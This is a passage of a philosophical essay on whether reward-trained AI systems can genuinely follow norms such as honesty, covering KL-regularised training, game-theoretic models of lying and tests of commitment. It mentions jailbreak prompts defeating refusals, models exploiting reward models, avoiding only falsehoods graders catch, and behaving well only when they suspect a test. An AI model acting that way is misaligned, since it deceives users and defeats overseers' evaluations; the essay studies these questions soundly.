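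Even for finitely many replies, the numbers 1, 2, 3 work only for choices between results that are certain. Once a system averages them over risks, small chances of inaccuracy become acceptable again. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of some number if its preferences satisfy four axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out these axioms, which are completeness (the agent can rank any two options), transitivity, independence and continuity (its preferences vary continuously with probabilities). Absolute priority for accuracy violates continuity, because it means that no gain in satisfaction can justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of inaccuracy.

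Sarma uses "incommensurability" to mean that one value has absolute priority over others. The term more usually describes values that people cannot put on one scale, which may violate completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. Someone who gives accuracy absolute priority always knows which reply to choose, but someone with incommensurable values in the usual sense may not. Evidence that people have such values is therefore not evidence that they have absolute boundaries.

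### Whether a trained model picks the highest-scoring output

A deployed model samples its text from a probability distribution and ordinarily receives no score. Premise 5 can therefore be, at most, the claim that training leaves the model assigning all probability to the output with the highest score.

Developers who use a drift penalty are not even aiming at that. They maximise the average reward minus β times the policy's drift from the starting model, where β is a number they choose. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is the average, over the outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the starting model's. The policy that does best on this combined measure is

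π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y an output, π_ref(y|x) the probability the starting model gives y, and r(x,y) the reward. Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, the combined measure equals β·log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π\*. Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise.

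Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability, one with reward 2 and the other with reward 1, and β is 0.5. The exponentials are e⁴ ≈ 54.6 and e² ≈ 7.4, so the probabilities become about 88% and 12%. The policy that scores best on the developers' own objective therefore gives the worse answer about one time in eight. If the better answer had started at 1%, it would rise to only about 7%. Real training only approximates the formula. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), developers cannot list every possible response, so the procedure samples some and updates the policy step by step.

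Dymetman shows that if the reward in this formula is 1 for respecting a norm and 0 for breaking it, the best policy approaches a filtered version of the starting model as β approaches zero. The filter removes the forbidden outputs and keeps the relative probabilities of the permitted ones. So a scalar reward can specify something much closer to a constraint than to a trade-off, at least in the ideal case. Dymetman warns that as β shrinks, a network that cannot represent the filtered distribution may produce only a handful of permitted outputs.

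For any β above zero, forbidden outputs keep some probability. If the starting model breaks the norm in 20% of its replies and β is 0.1, the best policy still breaks it about eleven times in a million replies. Its behaviour therefore has no absolute boundary, but it isn't clear that being bound by a norm requires one. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (2026) argues that limited agents often can't conform perfectly, and that they don't need to in order to be accountable, provided that they can come to see their errors and respond appropriately.

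Sarma anticipates part of this and replies that a model which happens to draw a lower-scoring word stops by chance, not because continuing is impermissible. Chance is indeed no substitute for commitment to a norm. But Sarma uses premise 5 to argue that a model trained by reward cannot stop for the right reason, and that premise describes a choice rule the model does not follow.

### How much of the penalty survives in current training

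Many developers have abandoned the penalty, which makes the formula matter less, but the penalty remains typical where the reward comes from human preferences. The usual reason, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Where the reward comes from checkable results, practice varies. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two large projects from 2025 that successfully trained reasoning models without the penalty. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used no KL term, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, set the KL coefficient to zero.

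There are still technical reasons to keep a penalty. In controlled experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the common training method GRPO collapsed without one when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, and its errors increased during training. That penalty measured how far the model had drifted from the recent version that generated the training data. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proposes a training method for agents that uses the same kind of penalty, and each improvement step has the same exponential solution described above.

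A penalty for moving away from a reference policy restrains training much less when the reference also moves. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds little consensus among the training recipes of leading open models, and analyses methods that regularly reset the reference to the latest policy. If every round reached its exact optimum, the exponentials would multiply. In the example with rewards 2 and 1, the probability of the better answer would rise from 88% after one round to 98% after two and 99.8% after three. Given enough rounds, the policy would approach the maximiser that Sarma describes, even though each round has its own penalty.

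The case against premise 5 should therefore not rest on the penalty alone. But removing the penalty does not guarantee that the model will come to produce the highest-scoring output. With a pass/fail reward there is usually no single highest-scoring output, because every correct answer earns 1. Huang and colleagues also construct a case in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six, and prove that ordinary reward training drives the probability of that answer close to zero while the average reward keeps rising. The probability eventually recovers, but this can take exponentially many steps. The case is artificial, though they expect the effect to persist in real training.

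Reward is also only one of the influences on a current model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that was first trained to imitate examples, then trained with reward and on-policy distillation, in which the model generates text and learns from another model's assessment of it. No single objective accounts for all of such a model's probabilities, even if reward contributed a great deal to them.

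### What selection by a number leaves behind

Sarma's argument depends mostly on premise 3, which confuses how a system was produced with how it operates. Imagine a search procedure that tries millions of short programs on old medication charts, scores each with a single number and keeps the one with the highest score. That program might contain a line that halts it whenever the dose field is empty. The search selected the line using a single number, but the line doesn't compare values when it runs, and no amount of user satisfaction will make the program continue. Sarma would rightly call this a rule, not a norm, but it shows that scalar selection can produce a system that stops when it detects a particular condition and doesn't trade that stop off against anything else.

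Sarma accepts this reasoning for human beings. Sarma answers the objection that people are also products of optimisation by arguing that evolution selected for fitness but left mechanisms that work by their own logic, including the brain's ability to override its reward signals. Reward training might leave similar mechanisms in a model. Sarma says the difference is that optimisation completely determines what an AI system does. But a deployed model need not be maximising anything, except in the loose sense that even an agent that does nothing maximises some quantity, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

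A model that represented its score and chose its words to raise that score would be much closer to what Sarma describes, and experiments on reward-seeking can test whether particular models do this. The failures Sarma cites, such as flattery, invented facts, and stated reasoning that played no part in reaching the conclusion, cannot settle the question. People do all of these things too, and Sarma says that they are then failing to use a capacity they have, so the same behaviour in a model can't prove that the capacity is missing.

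Sarma's replies to proposed ways out depend heavily on premise 3. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, and Sarma says that a refusal learned this way is by definition a weighted component of the reward function. On this account, a cleverly worded prompt gets past the refusal by changing the situation so that complying outscores refusing. Such prompts do show that the refusals were not absolute. But a disposition is not a component of the reward that produced it, and it may fail for other reasons. A prompt might disguise a request so that the model doesn't recognise it as harmful. Similarly, a pharmacist who hands over drugs against a forged prescription has been deceived, and has not traded her norm for something she valued more. An experimenter would have to distinguish cases where the model doesn't recognise a breach from cases where it recognises the breach and commits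 it anyway.

Sarma's point about internal representations is better. A pattern of activity inside a model may represent a norm without enforcing it, so finding one would not show that the norm governs the model. Sarma adds that any such pattern resolves into a scalar value when the model generates text. This adds little, because the numbers at that stage determine the probabilities of words and need not measure how good anything is. The signals that move a nurse's hand also have measurable strengths, but this doesn't imply that her duties can be traded off against other things. An internal state that registers a breach and reliably changes what the model does would count as evidence that the norm governs it, though one would still want to know how the model behaves when it has an incentive to break the norm.

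Sarma regards filters, which are separate programs that block certain outputs, as external management, and takes the need for them as confirmation that the model cannot govern itself. This doesn't follow, since hospitals have pharmacists check the prescriptions of doctors who care a great deal about getting doses right. Sarma makes the same objection to GRACE, a proposed design with a separate module for normative reasoning. Yet Sarma also allows that an institution could satisfy the criteria, and one part of an institution routinely restrains another. An assistant made up of a model and a good checker might therefore also qualify, even if the model alone didn't. Elsewhere Sarma treats it as an open design question whether a component that does not optimise could be the missing alarm. A simple word filter would be a poor candidate, because it can't distinguish a forbidden remark from a nurse's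 complaint that quotes one.

The last response to this objection is to train a model on written principles, as Anthropic's Constitutional AI does by having a model judge outputs against them. Sarma replies that the judgements still become a number, from which a model can learn that violations lower its expected reward but never that they are impermissible. The number does lose the reasons behind the judgement, but the model need not learn about rewards instead, because an update can make a violation less likely without teaching the model any fact about scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a stage of the method that uses no reward. In it, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and developers then train it on the revisions. This gives the model practice in producing reasons for a principle, though a model can produce such reasons without acting on them.

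### The case against scalar preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related objection to using a single number to represent human values, as a reward function does. Their objection does not depend on how a deployed model chooses. People judge options by concepts such as honesty, kindness and health, and these sometimes do not settle which option is better overall. In one of their examples, someone can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them.

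Slightly improving one of two options can show that they are not equal, even if neither seems better. *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2022) discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. If they were equally creative, a slightly more creative Michelangelo would be more creative than Mozart, but intuitively he would not be. Chang says that the two are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

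Single numbers cannot represent parity if a higher number always means better. If Mozart and Michelangelo had equal numbers, the slightest improvement to one would make him better than the other, and if their numbers were unequal, one would already be better. Parity is also not transitive, since Michelangelo and a slightly improved Michelangelo can both be on a par with Mozart even though the improved one is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren conclude that a machine would need a new kind of data about how pairs of items relate, which would be a considerable burden if Chang is right. They stress that parity is different from incomparability, because Michelangelo is plainly more creative than a very bad composer.

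The problem can arise whenever a rater compares two replies. One reply might tell the nurse bluntly that her colleague's mistake could have killed the patient, while a kinder one leaves this out. The rater may think each is good in a different way, but the reward model has to score both on one scale, so the policy is trained on a ranking that the rater did not fully hold.

Ordinary reward functions also have trouble with promises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that these functions add up scores for separate steps, each based on the current state, but whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. This is less of a problem when the reward depends on the prompt and the whole reply, as in the setting Huang and colleagues analyse. The problem returns when an assistant promises on Monday to notify the pharmacy on Tuesday, unless the person or system scoring Tuesday's work has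 a record of the promise.

Defenders of scalar reward argue that rational agents must have complete preferences, because others could lead an agent with gaps in its preferences through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues respond that an agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. If they are right, a system does not have to become an expected-reward maximiser as it becomes more capable, and developers could deliberately build one that doesn't.

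Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion than Sarma. They accept scalar reward for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. For general assistants, they want developers to aim at the norms of the assistant's role, as negotiated by the people it affects, and they suggest combining learned models with formal systems for reasoning about duties and arguments. They also describe training methods that give each value its own reward. These methods can give one value absolute priority over another, or maximise satisfaction while keeping inaccuracy under a fixed limit. The limit then works as a constraint, but somebody has to choose it, and the nurse can ask them to justify the choice.

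## The view that following norms can be part of rational choice

Sarma assumes that a system which maximises something cannot also follow norms for their own sake. Joseph Heath, who accepts much of Habermas's theory but works with the tools of economics, thinks a rational agent can do both, valuing truth-telling in itself as well as the results it hopes to get. He came to this position through an older dispute about whether seeking agreement in human speech is just another way of seeking results.

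### Habermas's case that strategic speech is parasitic

Habermas held that communicative action is the basic form of action and that strategic speech is "parasitic" on it. His argument uses two terms from the British philosopher J. L. Austin. An illocutionary act is what someone does in saying something, such as warning a skater that the ice is thin. A perlocutionary effect is what someone brings about by saying it, such as scaring the skater off the pond. Habermas thought that speakers can always declare their illocutionary aims openly, as in "I'm warning you", but that perlocutionary aims are different. For example, a woman who mentions thin ice because she wants the pond to herself can't very well give that as her reason.

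Her trick works only if the skater takes the remark for a real warning, and so takes her to be making a claim she could defend. The trick therefore depends on real warnings, which don't themselves depend on tricks. Habermas concluded that using language strategically derives from using it to reach understanding, and that the second use isn't reducible to the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two faults in this argument. Habermas adjusted Austin's terms so that illocutionary aims went with communicative action and perlocutionary aims with strategic action from the start, which nearly assumes the conclusion. He also left it unclear how much the normal use of language includes. The skater has to understand the warning and perhaps believe it, but she and the speaker need not agree on any norm. If normal use requires only that, its priority does not support the strong form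 of communicative action.

Even if lies depend on honest speech, that would not show that honest speech is more than a very useful tool. Forged banknotes work only because most notes are genuine, yet genuine notes are themselves a means of getting things.

### Johnson, Steinhoff and Blau

Most commentators agree that the argument fails, but they disagree about what follows. Critics including James Johnson (1991) deny that strategic actors must be selfish or must calculate in isolation. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, supports them on the point about isolation. Heath (1996), in *Is Language a Game?*, cites a remark by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that a player cannot treat other people's choices as mere statistics, because those people are guided by rational principles too. A strategic actor therefore has to see other people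 as reasoners, but she may do so only to predict what they will do, without thinking she owes them an answer.

Uwe Steinhoff (2009) goes furthest. He argues that all of Habermas's arguments for irreducibility fail, and that communicative action can be reduced to choosing means to ends, which Habermas denied, so the traditional means-ends theory of action is correct. On this view, the neighbours with the snowy road give each other reasons because they want an agreement that will last, and giving reasons is how people get one.

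This seems to misdescribe what happens when one neighbour hears a better argument. She changes her mind about the schedule because the argument is good, and she need not ask whether doing so serves an aim she already had. A defender of Steinhoff can reply that she wanted a fair schedule all along. But if a theorist may redescribe her aims this freely, the reduction becomes hard to refute and we learn less about her from it.

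Adrian Blau (2022) agrees that Habermas's argument fails but thinks the distinction between the two kinds of action is useful and can be justified by a better argument. In *Defending Instrumental Rationality against Critical Theorists*, Blau (2021) describes instrumental rationality as roughly the ability to pick good means to ends. He argues that its critics overstate their case, define it too narrowly and often criticize the wrong thing. On that description, someone can be good at choosing means and still speak honestly. A doctor who picks the clearest way to explain a risk uses the same ability as a salesman who picks the most frightening one.

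### A game in which words carry no information

Heath defends Habermas's conclusion with a different argument. In a review of *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, Neblo (2003) points out that Heath argues entirely on rational choice theorists' own terms. A small game shows the kind of difficulty involved.

Suppose the hospital's assistant knows whether the ward's rules require the nurse to report the error (state A) or not (state B). The nurse doesn't know, and the two states are equally likely. She chooses A (file a report) or B (don't file one), and gets a payoff of 1 if her choice matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant gets 1 if she chooses A and 0 otherwise. It can send her the message "A" or the message "B", and sending either one doesn't directly change its payoff. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

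There is no equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither side gains by departing alone) in which the messages are informative. If they were informative, one message would make A more likely than B, the other would make B more likely than A, and the nurse would file a report only after the first. But the assistant gains only when she files, so it would send the first message in both states, and she would learn nothing from it. The nurse therefore does no better than if she tossed a coin.

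In a sense, the assistant also loses by this, because it cannot convince her that the rules require a report even when they do.

The result depends on the conflict of interest. If the assistant also gained only when her choice matched the state, it could tell her the truth and she could rely on it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that, between these extremes, messages can be more precise the more the two sides' interests overlap.

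### Heath's argument from meaning

Heath's main target is an account of meaning that the American philosopher David Lewis published in 1969. In Heath's version of Lewis's game, a builder needs either a block or a slab and shouts one of two words. A helper, who knows only the word she heard, passes one item or the other. Both want her to pass the item the builder needs. In one equilibrium, each word reliably goes with one item, and the words come to mean "block" and "slab" by convention, although nobody assumed at the start that they meant anything.

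Vesperoni (2010), in *Essay on "Is Language a Game?" by Joseph Heath*, sets out two weaknesses that Heath finds in this account. The first is that the game also has "babbling" equilibria, in which the builder shouts at random and the helper ignores him. The second, which Heath thinks is more serious, is that on Lewis's account words have meaning only because the players' interests happen to coincide, and in a game of pure conflict they have no meaning in any equilibrium. Yet lying is possible only because a liar's words keep their ordinary meaning.

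A theorist could assume that words already have fixed meanings, so that conflict affects only whether hearers believe them. For such cases, the economist Joseph Farrell added a test that rejects any equilibrium a speaker could upset by saying something new and credible. The test rules out babbling, but some simple games have no equilibrium that passes it. Heath concludes that strategic reasoning cannot explain how people talk, even if their words already have fixed meanings. This is the least convincing step in his argument, because the test may just be too demanding.

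Heath also considers a proposal by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett to count the hearer's beliefs among the results of the game. If the hearer picked her beliefs for their payoffs, that would be wishful thinking. If she formed them from the evidence, she would have no strategy to choose, so the speaker's strategy could not be in equilibrium with hers.

Strategic reasoners may be honest when they deal with each other repeatedly, because people stop trusting liars. But repetition doesn't seem to explain why people settle on honesty, since Heath notes that repeated games have infinitely many equilibria. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Following the Rules*, a review of a later book by Heath, reports that he also rejects explanations based on punishment, altruism or long-range planning, and thinks that experiments with human players favour an account based on norms.

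Habermas thought that people can bind themselves to norms because they speak a meaningful language. Heath reverses this explanation. He thinks people can speak a meaningful language because they already follow norms, including norms for the use of words. This makes communicative action one kind of norm-governed action, and Heath (2001) includes norm-governed action in a wider theory of rational action.

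### Giving an act a value of its own

Heath (2011), in *Following the Rules*, expands rational choice theory to include norms. Tippit (2014), in *Modeling exogenous moral norms*, quotes the formal version:

v(a) = n(a) + Σ p(o|a) u(o).

Here v(a) is the overall value of an act a, and n(a) is how appropriate the act is under the agent's principles. The rest is ordinary expected utility, which multiplies the usefulness u(o) of each possible outcome o by its probability p(o|a) if the agent does a, and adds up the results. Economists usually value acts only for their outcomes, but Heath's agent also has preferences over acts themselves.

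Tippit reproduces an example of Heath's with three acts:

| Act | Appropriateness | Expected value of outcomes | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Second | 6 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| Third | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

An agent who cared only about outcomes would choose the third act. Heath's agent chooses the first, and is just as consistent.

Heath also describes choice as pruning a tree. The agent cuts off the branches that are impossible, then those that are forbidden, and picks the most desirable of what remains. This differs from the formula, because once an agent has pruned a forbidden act, no benefit can make the agent choose it. The formula gives a forbidden act zero for appropriateness, but the agent still chooses it if its outcomes are good enough. The agent would choose the third act, for example, if the expected value of its outcomes rose to 14. Tippit treats a score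 of zero as ruling an act out, and complains that the model leaves no room for breaking a norm, but the formula does allow an agent to break one. The formula also fits the Notre Dame review better than pruning does, since the review describes norms as having a weight that can outbalance desires. An agent that follows the formula would fail Sarma's test, which requires some boundaries that nothing outweighs.

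We can apply the formula to the nurse's game by giving every false message an appropriateness of −c and every true message an appropriateness of zero. The assistant gains at most 1 by lying, which happens when the lie turns a certain refusal into a certain report. If c is greater than 1, the assistant therefore does better by telling the truth, whatever the nurse does. She can then rely on both messages, and she is right every time instead of half the time.

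If c is less than 1, she gains nothing. The earlier proof still works, because the message that gets the report filed is worth 1 more to the assistant than the other message, and lying lowers its utility by only c. As long as the stakes stay at 1, an assistant with c = 0.9 is exactly as uninformative as one with c = 0. If the hospital raised the assistant's gain from a report to 5, c = 2 would no longer be enough.

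Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, give their players a weaker preference for honesty, which matters only when material payoffs are equal. They apply it to games where players want to coordinate. This preference would not help the nurse, because the assistant can gain by lying whenever she acts on what she hears.

A cost for false messages also presupposes that a message can be false. In a pure cheap-talk model, the words are arbitrary labels. *Meaningful Talk* points out that if such a game has one informative equilibrium, it has infinitely many, because the players could swap the labels. So c can explain why someone tells the truth in a language that already has meanings, but not where the meanings came from.

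### Whether the cost is a norm or just another payoff

In this game, a fine of 2 for lying, a pang of guilt worth 2 and a principle worth 2 are algebraically equivalent, so they all lead to the same choices. They lead to different choices when the circumstances change.

The economist David Rose, whose work Tippit discusses, asks what people do when they have a "golden opportunity", a chance to gain by doing wrong with no risk of detection. Fines and damage to reputation then no longer deter them. Guilt about harming others may still do so, but Rose argues that it weakens when the harm is spread thinly over many people. The only remaining restraint is guilt about the act itself. If the assistant's c disappears when nobody will check its message, c was only the expected penalty for being caught. A c that disappears when the lie would hurt nobody reflects a concern about harm, which is good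 to have but differs from a norm of honesty.

Another test is what an agent chooses to find out. Tippit describes a model by the economist Matthew Rabin with two kinds of agent, one that weighs expected harm against expected gain and one that obeys a rule against acts that are too likely to do harm. If each would gain 0.3 from an act with a 25% chance of doing harm worth 1, and the rule forbids only acts with more than a 30% chance of harm, both agents go ahead.

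Each agent can now take a free check that reveals for certain whether the act does harm. The agent that weighs the harm accepts, because it expects 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05 without the check and 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 with it, since it can then act only in the three cases out of four where the act is harmless. The rule-follower declines, because its rule disregards risks under 30%, so it expects the full 0.3 if it stays ignorant and only 0.225 if it checks. It then does harm one time in four. Rabin proves more generally that agents who can manipulate their own beliefs are more likely to do harm if they follow moral constraints than if they have moral preferences.

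This counts against the view that rule-like behaviour is always the better sign. An assistant could follow a norm against saying what it believes is probably false by not looking up the noon order. A norm that required it to look before answering would prevent this. So the content of the norm matters as well as whether the agent has one.

Norms also differ from fines because a good argument can remove a norm, but it can remove a fine only by persuading the person who imposed it. Heath builds this into the theory by drawing on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats beliefs and other commitments as moves in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. On this account, someone who accepts a principle takes on a commitment that others may question, so a fixed number inside a machine would not amount to accepting a principle, even if it had exactly the same effect as c.

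Swindal (2013), in *Norms and Causes*, objects that this leaves out how norms move an individual to act. A person often has several acceptable options, and a record of her commitments doesn't explain why she chose one of them. Heath even denies that intentions cause actions. On his account, people ascribe intentions to each other when they keep track of who is committed to what. Swindal's objection matters for the nurse because she wants to know whether the assistant will be honest in a situation nobody has tried. For that she needs to know what produces its honesty, and a list of the commitments it has kept is only indirect evidence.

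### Speakers rewarded for what hearers do

The speaker in the nurse's game had a self-interested goal. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) simulated speakers whose only goal was to benefit the hearer, and many of the speakers' messages were still false.

There were nine objects, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. Each colour and shape was worth some number of points. For example, green added 2, blue subtracted 2 and being a circle added 1. The hearer saw three objects and had to choose one without knowing these values. The speaker knew all the values and could send one message about one feature, such as "green is worth 2". The hearer believed any message it received.

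Sumers and colleagues compared three speakers. The belief-based speaker aimed to make the hearer's beliefs accurate. The action-based speaker picked out the best object and tried to get the hearer to choose it. A third, "combined" speaker considered how its message would change the hearer's beliefs, and tried to maximise the points the hearer would get by acting on them. These are averages over all 84 possible sets of three objects:

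| Speaker | True messages | Hearer chose the best object | Points on this choice | Points if the hearer used the message in other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-based | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Action-based | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The two speakers rewarded for the hearer's decisions lied about two-thirds of the time, and their hearers got more than twice as many points. The lies were typically exaggerations, such as claiming that circles were worth 2 when the best object on offer was a circle. The hearer then chose well but was left with a false belief that would mislead it in other sets of objects. A hospital assistant might similarly tell a hurried nurse that 10 milligrams of the sedative is usually fatal. She would report the error tonight but then misjudge the next patient.

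The speakers sent true messages more often when Sumers and colleagues had them choose a message with all nine objects in view. The share of true messages rose to 44% for the action-based speaker and 53% for the combined one. The combined speaker's hearers averaged 0.95 points in later sets, compared with 0.54 for the belief-based speaker's hearers. In the limit where speakers always picked their best message, the combined speaker sent only true messages. The action-based speaker still sent false messages half the time, because its only objective was to get the hearer to choose the single best object.

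So a speaker that values only outcomes can be perfectly honest if it takes a wide enough range of decisions into account. In Heath's terms, its n(a) is zero for every message. It is honest only because honesty is useful, and would presumably stop being honest if it went back to considering a narrower range of decisions.

The belief-based speaker never lied, but it wasn't following a norm of honesty. Its payoff formula gives an infinite penalty to any message that leads the hearer to rule out the truth, so the penalty depends on an outcome, namely what the hearer believes. If a suspicious hearer believed the opposite of whatever it was told, this speaker would state falsehoods to get the truth across.

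These are simulations of very simple speakers, and Sumers and colleagues say that experiments with people are still needed. The most important limitation is that the simulated hearers are credulous. A nurse who noticed the exaggerations would start to discount them, and the advantage of lying would shrink.

### What follows for AI systems

If Steinhoff is right, optimising does not disqualify a language model from communicative action, since people who reach agreement also choose means to ends. The neighbour who argues openly for a schedule would still differ from the one who lies about a bad back, but the difference would lie in their aims and the methods they are willing to use. A critic of the hospital's assistant would have to identify a bad aim or a bad method, not just point out that the assistant has aims.

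If Heath is right, the question is what the system values, and in particular whether it treats the fact that a claim is false or unjustified as a reason not to make it. If developers penalise false statements in training, the model might learn to avoid falsehoods generally, to avoid only those that graders catch, or to make claims too vague to be called wrong. All of these can get similar scores in training, so developers can't tell from the score which one they got. Testing the model with Rose's golden opportunity would be a better guide, if an experimenter can convince the model that it has one.

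Heath might resist extending the theory to such a system because of how it acquired its norms. In Heath's account, upbringing gives people a general readiness to put norms ahead of their wants, but doesn't determine which norms they follow. Neblo replies that research in developmental psychology contradicts this, because it shows that children learn particular norms along with the general readiness, that adults use sanctions to teach both, and that the sanctions remain part of why people conform. If Neblo is right, a model that is honest partly because of penalties isn't so different from a person.

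Heath's argument about meaning gives limited support to the view that AI systems can engage in communicative action, because it concerns how a community could come to have a language at all. Even if pure strategists could never have created a language, a pure strategist can use one that other people created. Language models learned what words mean from text that people wrote, so their fluency is no evidence that they value honesty. Even if Habermas is right that strategic speech is parasitic, a model could still speak strategically. It would be relying on other speakers' honesty, and hearers might stop believing what they read if too much of it came from such models.

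This is easier to apply to claims about facts than to claims about what is right. In the nurse's game, the assistant knew what the ward's rules required, but there is no comparable fact for it to pass on when she asks whether the rules are fair. According to the Notre Dame review, Heath thinks that moral judgements are about the social rules governing how people treat each other, and that people can criticise those rules only from within, a piece at a time. On that view, the assistant could argue against the reporting rule by appealing to another norm the ward accepts, such as protecting patients. The reviewer doubts that moral judgements are about social rules, and knows people who are committed to good theoretical reasoning but not to the core of any morality worthy of the name. An assistant could likewise be careful to report the chart accurately but indifferent to whether the hospital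 is treating the nurse fairly.

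## The view that reliable commitment to norms is enough

A nurse who has worked with an honest AI assistant for years still can't tell whether it is committed to honesty or has just never had enough to gain by lying. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) think the difference lies in what the assistant would do if it did have enough to gain. On their view, if it would still be honest, it acts from the norm of honesty, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour and whether or not the assistant is conscious.

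### Acting from a principle

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take their standard from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls counted people as full members of society if they had two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand, apply and act from principles of fair cooperation. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. Rawls left claims about the soul or the nature of mind out of the definition so that citizens with different religions and philosophies could accept it.

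Understanding the principles doesn't take much philosophy, since Rawls expected children to learn them at school. Applying them means judging cases, such as whether a proposed law would take away some group's equal liberties. Experimenters can test whether a machine can do both.

Acting from a principle is harder to define. Rawls contrasted it with acting merely in accordance with a principle, as people do when they obey because it happens to suit them. Peace among such people lasts only until the balance of power shifts, because they will then defect. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that Rawls needed the distinction because of this instability, which doesn't depend on how people feel. He needed citizens who are disposed to keep to the principles in the full range of political circumstances, including those where defecting would serve their interests. On this reading, the difference need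 not be an inner motive that only a conscious being could have. Conscious feelings may sustain the disposition in people, but training, a written constitution or a monitor that intercepts forbidden actions might sustain it in a machine.

They extend the argument from Rawls's principles to moral norms in general, so it covers the nurse's case. An assistant that acts from the norm would still tell her to report the error even if the hospital began to rate the assistant by how few errors the ward reports.

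Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine could act from norms, but they deny that any current system has either moral power. They doubt that a language model on its own ever will, partly because the powers belong to someone who keeps commitments over a lifetime, and a single run of a model may last a few minutes. They also think the software that now gives models memory and tools is not enough. They don't expect the powers to emerge as models improve, so developers would have to design for them. In their view, today's models understand morality well but are "deeply inconstant" in acting on it.

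### The majority and minority test

To find out whether a system complies only when it suits, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest placing it in a democratic process, sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority, and checking whether its commitment changes. For example, a committee of nine might vote on whether the majority may take the minority's share of some computing time. The system is among the seven who would gain in one run and the two who would lose in another. An opportunistic system will appeal to fairness only when it would lose.

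Nobody can run this experiment cleanly on a person. Someone who has been in the minority remembers it when she joins the majority, and an experimenter can't return her to her earlier state. With a model, the experimenter can start from the same state thousands of times and change one detail each time. Researchers can also alter the activity inside a model to see which premises in its reasoning affect its conclusion. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that people can't be certain of their own motives, as Kant observed, so it would be unfair to demand from machines a proof that no human can give.

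The test works only if the system has something to gain. A model that is indifferent to computing time will vote the same way whichever side it is on, so its consistency won't be evidence of fairness. The experimenter must first find something the model pursues, perhaps the completion of a task, and set up the test so that the unfair option helps the model achieve it.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A model that defects in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without defecting, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Even a much longer record would cover only situations like those in the trials. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention this complication and set it aside, but it matters a lot here because an opportunistic model that suspects a test will behave just like a committed one.

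A deeper problem is that people can reliably respect others' rights out of self-interest. A citizen might do so only because she expects God to punish her if she doesn't. She will respect those rights in the majority and in the minority, in public and in private, so her conduct is as dependable as Rawls could wish. A model convinced that its graders were always watching would be in much the same position. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could widen the range of circumstances to include one where the citizen loses her faith. But to know which belief to remove, the experimenter needs some idea of why she behaves well.

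The monitor that intercepts forbidden actions raises the same doubt as Sarma's filters. A clerk who never steals because someone else keeps the cash drawer locked is reliable but not necessarily honest.

### Commitments that survive failure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, agrees that commitment is what counts but denies that it is a disposition to behave well. On this account, a system that breaks a norm it is committed to is open to blame, and one that complies without the commitment deserves no praise. Fleig-Goldstein borrows from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami the idea that committed people are ready to criticise themselves or accept criticism from others when they fail, and to try to do better. A disposition to acquire a disposition isn't enough either, because someone may be prone to become a compulsive social media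 user without thinking that they ought to.

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural sign of commitment that engineers could measure, called meta-reflection. It is the capacity to change how one works when one's limits change, so as to keep doing as well as those limits allow. Suppose the assistant normally reads every order since the patient's admission before commenting on a dosing error, and the hospital then cuts its time to a few seconds. If it has only learned a routine, it will start with the oldest order and run out of time before it reaches the orders from noon today, whereas an assistant committed to accuracy will read the latest orders first and tell the nurse what it hasn't checked. The limits at which it stops adapting show how strong the commitment is.

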